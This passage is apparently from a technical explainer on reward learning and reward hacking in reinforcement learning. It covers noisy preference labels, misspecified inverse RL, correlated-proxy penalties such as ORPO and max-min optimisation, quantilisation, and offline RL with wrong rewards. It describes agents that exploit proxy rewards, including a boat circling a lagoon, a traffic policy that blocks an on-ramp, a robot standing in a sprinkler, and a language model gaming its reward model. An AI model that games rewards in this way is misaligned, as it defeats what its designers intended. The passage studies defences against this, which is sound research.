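P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R̂(τ₁)) / (exp(R̂(τ₁)) + exp(R̂(τ₂)))

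The probability that the person picks clip 1 depends only on the difference between the two rewards: it is 50 percent for a difference of 0, 73 percent for 1 and 95 percent for 3. Training adjusts R̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the policy then maximises R̂. Because the person can judge a clip from anywhere, this is also a form of decoupled feedback.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a probability that the label ends up the wrong way round. If this probability is the same number ε for every pair, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability above, then:

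P(label favours clip 1) = (1 − ε) P + ε (1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε) P

The factor 1 − 2ε equals J when both error rates are ε, but flipped comparisons also distort the reward in a way that flipped verdicts do not. At ε = 0.3, labels favor the better clip 68 percent of the time when the true difference in reward is 3, and 70 percent when it is 6. A model fitted to these frequencies without allowing for flips infers differences of 0.76 and 0.84. It still ranks the clips correctly, but a fault that is twice as bad as another looks only slightly worse, which can change the best policy when the agent has to trade one fault against another. Fitting the formula that includes flips avoids this if ε is known.

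### Filtering out suspicious labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, try to identify the wrong labels without knowing how many there are. They rely on the observation that neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Early in training, a label that the reward model finds very improbable is therefore more likely to be wrong. Their method works as follows:

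1. Before any comparisons, the agent explores, with a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The reward model learns to predict this temporary reward, so it doesn't start from random values.
2. People then compare clips. For each pair, the method computes −ln of the probability that the reward model gives to the chosen label.
3. It keeps labels that score below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update, plus an allowance for unstable predictions that shrinks over time.
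4. It reverses labels that score above 6.9, meaning that the model gave them a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out the rest for now.
5. The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels, the policy trains on the reward model, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

Cheng and colleagues built RIME on PEBBLE, an existing method that trusts every label. They also tried a simpler filter that drops the labels with the highest loss. The share it drops rises during training, up to a cap of 30 percent. With 30 percent of labels flipped at random, the results were:

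| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Simple filter | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs, return | 1,000 | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Walking on four legs, return | 4,000 | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, success | 20,000 | 22.0% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Hammering a nail, success | 80,000 | 8.6% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

Filtering helps against random flips, although the simple filter achieves most of the gain on two of these tasks. RIME still needs more comparisons as the error rate rises. On the two-legged task, halving the comparisons lowered its return from 741 to 493.

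Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had designed by hand. That function served as the truth, so some of the disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than mistakes. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons and did much better than PEBBLE.

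RIME also has several thresholds and rates of its own that someone has to set, so it doesn't remove tuning altogether.

### Errors that follow the clips

People are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs of clips than on others. Li and colleagues therefore let the probability of a flipped label depend on the pair. In one version, a simulated teacher makes more mistakes when two clips look alike. In another, which they call margin-dependent noise, the errors occur on pairs for which the current reward model predicts almost equal rewards.

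They ran RIME on three simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs per setting. These are the average final returns on two of them:

| Task and type of error | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker, small margin | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
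| HalfCheetah, similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| HalfCheetah, small margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

On HalfCheetah, small-margin errors did much more harm than random ones when the error rate was high. RIME's filter is unlikely to catch small-margin errors, because when the model gives each clip a probability of one half, a wrong label scores 0.69, the same as a right one. On Walker, though, small-margin errors usually did less harm than random ones. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

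Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not filter labels, including PEBBLE. On HalfCheetah, at least one of these methods beat RIME in 94 percent of the settings. The figure was 63 percent on Walker and 56 percent on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75 percent of the time, so RIME came first more often than chance would suggest on Walker and the four-legged robot. The study supports the claim that a filter built for random errors can do worse than no filter, but it does not show that filtering is generally useless.

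Errors on similar clips can have little effect on learning, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, as with faulty verifiers. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 45.8 percent of the time, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where a wrong choice does little harm.

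### Wrong assumptions about how people act

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward determines their actions. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are more likely to take actions with higher long-term value. Nobody expects such models to be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred reward.

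Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that misspecification can greatly change the inferred reward. They measure the error with a distance called STARC, which removes differences that cannot affect how the rewards rank policies, rescales the rewards, and compares what remains. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Comparing the rewards number by number wouldn't work, because a tiny reward for turning left is numerically close to a tiny reward for turning right, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

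Skalse and Abate prove that, under the usual behavioural models, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible if an analyst gets the person's discount factor even slightly wrong.

A person with a discount factor of 0.95 can go straight to a goal or through a halfway point. Adding 95 points for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 100 points for the step from there to the goal doesn't change the person's behaviour, since 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. An observer therefore can't tell whether the person has the original reward or the altered one. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the altered reward makes the detour worth 4 points less, which may be enough to change the best route.

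The same happens if the analyst is slightly wrong about how the environment responds. Suppose a person on an icy grid who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If moves to the left earn the opposite values, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour on ice. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the person goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

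These theorems assume that almost any reward function is possible, and they describe the worst one. In the first example, with a discount factor of 0.951 instead of 0.99, hidden rewards would have to be 40 times as large to shift the value of the detour by 4 points. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards in advance could restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. Some mistakes are also harmless, such as misjudging how random a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are, which doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies.

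*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers can reduce the mistakes by adding detail to the behavioural model or learning it from data. However, Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that when the model and the reward are learned from the same behaviour, a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate what a person wants from how they fall short of it. They recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence and checking the inferred reward before relying on it.

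### Low error, bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a reward model can fit human judgements almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy, even if those judgements contain no mistakes. The result depends on the new policy visiting different states from those in the data used to learn the reward.

Suppose 1 percent of the training data for the boat comes from the lagoon, and rewards range from 0 to 1. A learned reward that is right everywhere else but gives the lagoon 1 instead of 0 has an average error of only 0.01 on this data. The best policy for this reward may still be to stay in the lagoon, where the reward is always wrong.

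Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But the average error may have to be extremely small. With 10,000 equally common state-action pairs, an average error of 0.001 still allows an error of 10 on a single pair, which is far more than the whole range of rewards.

STARC avoids this problem because it compares whole reward functions, and a small STARC distance limits how much true reward the policy can lose. But computing the distance requires the true reward, so STARC is more useful for theory and simulated tests than for checking a reward model in practice.

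Small errors can also matter when they recur at every step. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal gives a large reward M, but pursuing it commits the agent to spending a long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward also gives M/20 for each step spent in a useful intermediate state, the agent maximizes that reward by staying there forever. A person might cause such an error by approving of the intermediate state because of where it leads.

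*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments with language models in which reward models that ranked answers more accurately did not necessarily train better policies. This fits the proofs, but Shang and colleagues' work suggests another reason, which is that some ranking errors are harmless.

One remedy is to collect judgements on what the current policy does. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to a reward written by a designer. They train a policy on the current reward, compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, update the correction, and repeat. If the policy finds a way to exploit the reward, that behaviour therefore appears in the next set of comparisons.

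At first, their training objective favours changing the written reward as little as possible. Where the written reward already ranks two trajectories correctly, the objective discourages any correction. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from overrating bad behaviour. These preferences fade over time in case that assumption is wrong.

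They tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacking, including insulin dosing and traffic control. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative did significantly better on any task. On three of the four tasks, the method significantly beat every alternative in at least one round. Some methods that learned the reward from scratch got worse as they received more comparisons, because small changes in the reward could cause large changes in the policy.

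Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons are free of errors, account for long-term consequences, and cover every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies. In the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward. Even so, when the researchers trained longer on the repaired reward for insulin dosing, the true reward eventually fell.

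## Limiting how hard a doubtful reward is optimised

Even a carefully repaired reward can contain undiscovered errors, and a policy optimised hard enough for that reward may exploit them. Designers can respond by limiting the optimisation, but this sacrifices some performance if the reward was right. It therefore matters how they limit it and what guarantee they get in return.

### Choosing at random among good options

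Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. Everitt and colleagues analysed it in their model of corrupt reward. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

They assume the same easy conditions under which their Bayesian agent could still lose almost everything, including that at most q of the n states are corrupt and at least a share 1 − δ of all states is worth δ or more. With the threshold set to δ = 1 − √(q/n), the agent's long-run regret per step is at most:

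1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. The threshold is then 0.968, and at least 32 states reach it. At worst, one of these is the corrupt state and has a true reward of zero, but the agent picks it only about 3 percent of the time. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least 0.94, and its regret is at most 0.06. If one state in ten is corrupt, the bound on regret rises to 0.53.

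Choosing at random helps because, in the worst case, the corrupted reward is in the state the agent ranks highest, as in the lagoon example. An agent that always goes to its top-ranked state can lose all its true reward because of one false reading. If false readings were scattered at random, choosing at random would bring no benefit.

The guarantee applies to the average over the agent's random choices, so a single run can still end badly. Everitt and colleagues tried quantilisation on the small grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.765, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. The standard deviation over 100 runs was 0.32. With only one good tile, the average fell to 0.049, well below the 0.45 or so that an even choice between the good tile and the corrupt one would give. Lowering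 the threshold to 0.2 raised the average to 0.378. The guarantee doesn't cover this grid, because most of its tiles were worth only 0.1.

How well quantilisation works also depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomises over the two states avoids it half the time.

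The same problem arises when an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place and must choose among policies. If many policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state, sampling among them gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to collect their reward from separate sets of states. Their bound for this version is often weak, and the agent would first have to evaluate every fixed policy, which they acknowledge is impractical.

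Quantilisation might work in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where circling a lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than racing. An agent that accepted a score 20 percent below the maximum could choose at random from many policies that win the race. But the agent would have to count the many slightly different ways of circling as one option.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also makes an agent act partly at random. It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximising the reward plus this bonus is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a specific set of altered rewards. An altered reward belongs to the set if this quantity, added up over the episode and averaged over the policy's behaviour, is at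 most a constant ε:

log Σ exp(original reward − altered reward)

The sum runs over all actions in a state. In a one-step task with two actions and ε = 1, an adversary can lower the reward by up to 1 if the agent always takes the same action, but by at most 0.31 on average if the agent takes both equally often. The difference, 0.69, is the entropy of choosing evenly between two actions.

The entropy bonus protects against rewards that are somewhat lower than the original, but giving high reward at every step in a lagoon that has no real value is a much larger error. Eysenbach and Levine also found that the policy becomes robust only if the entropy bonus is fairly large.

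### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

Designers often already have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as recorded human play or a controller in use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a base policy to define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking.

They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal under the behaviour they expect. In a traffic simulator, for example, a designer who wants short commutes might reward average speed, since faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained on this reward learned to stop a car on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving freely while the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

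Their definition uses the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with later visits discounted. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, greater than zero, over the base policy's occupancy measure:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation]

This rules out mirror worlds, because reversing the true reward turns a correlation of r into −r. But the proxy can still be wrong by any amount in states the base policy never visits, and by large amounts in states it rarely visits. A learned reward also qualifies if it predicts the true reward well on the base policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

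A policy optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is reward hacking. A policy whose true reward is only slightly higher than the base policy's isn't hacking, even if a much higher true reward is possible.

### How much true reward the proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, using the spread of rewards under the base policy. They prove that:

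true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the base policy's, μ₀:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

The sum runs over all state-action pairs. Because each term is divided by μ₀, χ² rises steeply when the learned policy spends more time on a pair that the base policy rarely visits. If a pair takes up 1 percent of the time under the base policy and 10 percent under the learned policy, it adds 0.81 to χ². If its share rises to 50 percent instead, it adds 24.

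The proof starts by standardising both rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

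The lagoon shows why the distance from the base policy matters even when r is high. Suppose human players spend 1 percent of their time there, where the score is 1 and the true reward is 0. Everywhere else the two rewards are equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The correlation r is then 0.98. A policy that stays in the lagoon gains 0.99 standard deviations in score, but its χ² divergence from the base policy is 99. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 1.00 standard deviations in true reward, close to the actual loss of 0.99.

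A policy with a positive bound provably beats the base policy, but such a policy may not exist. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where the bound is never positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. A designer who relies on the bound there would keep the base policy, which avoids hacking but gains nothing. For the same r, they also construct an environment where maximising the bound gives the best policy for the true reward.

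### Penalising where the policy goes

The bound suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ². In theory, λ should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The usual KL penalty for language models compares action probabilities instead of the states the policies reach.

In a long task, small changes in actions can add up to a large change in states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities to it, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty for diverging from the base policy is therefore large if it compares states but small if it compares actions.

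They also prove that a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ², can't provide a general guarantee at any strength. For each penalty and strength, they construct an environment where a policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but does worse on the true reward.

Their construction resembles a boat that can turn from the main channel into a dead-end lagoon, where the proxy is high and the true reward is low. At each step, the boat has a 1 percent chance of turning in under the base policy and a 2 percent chance under the new one. With a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the share of discounted time it spends in the lagoon from 50 to 67 percent. The two rewards agree in other parts of the environment, which keeps their overall correlation positive. With a longer horizon and proportionally smaller probabilities, the two policies choose almost the same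 actions, but the boat still spends about a third more of its time in the lagoon under the new policy.

For language models that give one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. They can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its actions then affect its later inputs.

Switching from KL to χ² can still help in the single-response case. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy, its KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio (about 6.9), while its χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. A model trained with KL may therefore produce nonsensical text if the reward model scores it highly enough.

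### Training with a discriminator

An agent can't calculate its occupancy measure directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), estimates the ratio μ/μ₀ with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Both the current policy and the base policy act in the environment.
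2. The discriminator trains on pairs of states and actions from both. With perfect training, its output d(s, a) is the logarithm of μ/μ₀, so a pair that is ten times as common under the current policy gets about 2.3.
3. The average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's behaviour gives an estimate of χ².
4. The algorithm lowers the proxy reward of each pair by (λ/√χ²) × exp(d).
5. A standard policy gradient algorithm, PPO, updates the policy with these reduced rewards.

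The exponential makes large discriminator outputs unstable, so the researchers cap the penalty and ignore the top and bottom 1 percent of values when they estimate χ².

They tested ORPO in five environments where optimising the proxy led to hacking:

- In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitated a standard model of human driving.
- In a simulated pandemic, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost. The base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
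- In the glucose simulator, the true reward measured the patient's health risk, and the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin. The base policy imitated an existing insulin controller.
- For a language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The base policy was the model before reinforcement learning.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler made them all appear watered. The base policy came from training on the true reward and then making 10 percent of actions random.

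The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | States and actions, χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
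| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than its base policy. Penalising actions prevented this, but hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalising states and actions together worked better in all four environments where the two approaches differ. It closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the glucose task, but it closed only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Penalising states alone did less well in traffic, reaching −2.18.

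For the language model, the χ² penalty's advantage over KL was small on average but larger in the worst run. GPT-4o mini chose the χ² model's response over the base model's in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons across the five runs. For KL, the range was 12 to 54 percent, because the model hacked the reward in one run.

Results depend heavily on the penalty strength, but finding the best strength requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. In the glucose task, five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the base policy. In theory, a stronger penalty should only bring the policy closer to the base policy, so errors in the discriminator or the training probably contributed to this result.

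The penalty strengths that worked best were also probably weaker than the theory's guarantee requires. They correspond to an r of 0.98 in traffic, glucose and the tomato grid, and 0.9998 in the pandemic. Proxies that leave out political cost or value cheap insulin over health are unlikely to have an r that high.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO's objective comes from a bound that isn't always tight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and choose the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. For a given policy, the worst-case true gain is:

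r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Any reward in the set is r times the standardised proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with it. An adversary can choose only the uncorrelated part, and does the most harm by lowering the reward wherever the new policy spends more time than the base policy. The adversary can't take away the proxy gain, which comes from part of the policy's shift. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest of the shift has length √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

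In the lagoon example, this formula gives a loss of 0.99 standard deviations, which is exactly the true loss. In another case, if r is 0.8 and a policy has gained one standard deviation in proxy reward, its χ² must be at least 1.

| χ² | True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst-case true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

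The exact worst case is a much better guarantee than the other when the policy has moved as little from the base policy as its proxy gain allows. Otherwise the two guarantees are close. They always reach zero at the same point, where the squared proxy gain equals (1 − r²) × χ², so the same policies provably beat the base policy under both, and only the guaranteed margin differs. Training on the two objectives can still produce different policies, because they trade proxy reward against distance differently.

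Liu and colleagues use the same kind of discriminator as ORPO but train it for longer in each round. To separate the effect of the extra training, they also ran ORPO with the better-trained discriminator. The first four columns show average true reward. The last two show worst-case scores, standardised so that the base policy scores 0, and exclude states it never visits.

| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
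|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not tested | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies had far better worst-case scores in most environments, but they didn't consistently earn more true reward. ORPO earned more in traffic, the tomato grid and the language model task. Max-min earned more in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but ORPO nearly matched it when given the better discriminator, so most of the improvement in those two tasks seems to come from estimating the occupancy ratio more accurately.

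All the worst-case scores are negative, so training did not fully solve the max-min problem, since keeping the base policy would have scored 0. The max-min policies did beat their base policies on the true reward in all five environments, but the theory didn't guarantee this.

Assuming more about the true reward can make the worst case less extreme. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights, and the designer can see from these weights which features the policy neglects.

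On the pandemic task, this version reached a true reward of −9.90, the best of any method tested there. Its worst-case score over rewards built from the proxy's features was positive, at 0.65 on the pandemic task and 0.20 on the traffic task. The worst-case scores fell to −0.17 and −0.12 when recalculated with the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks. The guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features, and omitting a relevant feature is a common way to get a reward wrong.

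### What a designer has to supply

Both methods require a good base policy. Beating a bad one means little, and the correlation is informative only if the base policy shows enough of the desired behaviour. If the true reward is given only for finishing a race and the base policy never finishes, the true reward doesn't vary, so r is undefined. In four of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a reasonable policy already existed. In the fifth, the tomato grid, they made the base policy by training on the true reward, which wouldn't be possible in practice.

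The correlation also compares rewards one step at a time. A boat might earn proxy reward for each buoy it passes but true reward only at the finish line. Even if the boats that pass the most buoys always finish first, the two rewards rarely arrive at the same step, so r can be close to zero. Under the theory, the proxy would then need a heavy penalty even though it ranks whole races correctly.

The designer also has to know or estimate the correlation r. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the base policy's behaviour with the true reward and calculating a confidence interval for r. With 50 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.8, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2 provably beats the base policy only if r is above 0.71. The interval extends below that, so these labels wouldn't be enough to guarantee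 an improvement. Consecutive states in one episode tend to be similar, so the designer would need more labels than this calculation suggests.

Low guesses for r often led to bad policies in practice, although they are safe in theory because a lower r makes the worst case worse for any policy with a positive proxy gain. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in four environments at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 13 of these 36 combinations gave a higher true reward than the base policy. In the traffic environment, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did, while r = 0.1 gave a true reward of −1,428, compared with −1,004 for the base policy.

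ORPO beat the base policy in 15 of 36 combinations when they converted the same values of r into penalty strengths. They note that this isn't a full test of ORPO because the conversion covers only a narrow range of strengths. But all nine of ORPO's tomato policies scored below 1, while Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 or more at similar strengths, so implementation details apparently matter as much as the choice of r.

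Liu and colleagues say they chose r for their main results by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward. But in the tomato grid, six other values of r had better worst-case scores than the one they chose. Their choice had the highest true reward and the fewest visits to states unknown to the base policy.

Neither guarantee covers states and actions that the base policy never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, so that reward could be arbitrarily low, and χ² is infinite for any policy that goes there. Methods that learn from recorded data face a similar problem and often assume the worst about whatever the data doesn't cover.

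The discriminator has to detect these visits during training. In the traffic task, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04 percent of its discounted time on unvisited state-action pairs, and the max-min policy spent none. The discriminator found no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

The restriction also applies to good new strategies. If the CoastRunners course has a faster route that no human player has taken, neither method can guarantee that taking it is an improvement, and a well-trained discriminator would push the boat away from it.

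## Learning from recorded data whose reward labels are wrong

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, and cannot try new actions in the environment. Murphy calls the policy that produced the recordings the behaviour policy. The simplest way to use the recordings is behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards and imitates the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can improve on the behaviour policy. For example, an agent learning to race a boat could join the first half of one recorded race to the second half of another.

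### Why offline learners are pessimistic

To improve on the recorded behavior, the learner has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took. Some of these estimates will be too high, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one of those. Suppose 20 untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 estimates is about 1.9 on average. An online agent would try that action, get a low reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

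Most modern offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about states and actions with little or no data. Some penalize rarely recorded actions. Some keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, much as ORPO does in online training. Others evaluate each policy by the lowest value estimate that fits the data.

### Good policies from wrong labels

Researchers designed offline reinforcement learning algorithms for correct reward labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested them after replacing every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

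The researchers used 15 datasets from D4RL, a popular benchmark, and 15 from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The D4RL data come from three simulated robots that are meant to run forwards: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah. The five algorithms were ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular with practitioners; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, including the runs for tuning.

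The table shows ATAC's average score over ten runs on some of the D4RL datasets. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, "replay" recordings come from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" recordings come from both a half-trained policy and an expert.

| Recordings | Behaviour policy | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
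|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

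On the hopper's medium data, all three wrong rewards gave much better policies than imitation, and slightly better ones than the true reward. The negated reward penalises the hopper for staying upright and moving forwards, yet the policy ATAC learned from it kept the hopper upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings.

Part of the advantage of wrong labels over the true reward comes from a change to the data. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls of the hopper and the walker before training on wrong labels. When they also removed the falls before training on the true reward, ATAC's score rose from 5.6 to 18.8 on the hopper's random data and from 84.8 to 88.1 on its medium data.

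The same change makes the worst failures harder to interpret. CQL's score on the walker's medium data fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But it also fell to 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed, so the wrong labels may not be to blame. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's value estimates become unstable without signals that mark the end of an episode. This explanation doesn't apply to the halfcheetah's failure on medium-expert data, because that robot's episodes never end early.

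The researchers recorded 110 attempts at each robot arm task and tested the policies on new goal positions. In the peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82 to 92 percent of attempts with every reward, and behaviour cloning in 58 percent. In the task of picking objects from a bin, behaviour cloning succeeded in 72 percent of attempts, and ATAC in 41 percent even with the true reward. Behaviour cloning often did better than ATAC on the robot arm tasks, so similar results with right and wrong rewards don't always mean the policy is good.

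Shin, Dragan and Brown had noticed part of this effect earlier. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023, first released in 2021), they replaced the rewards in 17 D4RL tasks with zeros or with their average. By their measure, performance fell by less than 20 percent in 12 of the tasks. They explained the results on expert data by showing that their algorithm becomes behaviour cloning when every reward is zero. That can't explain how an agent outperforms both the behaviour policy and its clone.

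### Staying where the data are

Li and colleagues attribute this to a property of the algorithms together with a property of the data. The first, which they call a survival instinct, is that pessimism gives an agent a reason to stay within the recorded states and actions for as long as possible.

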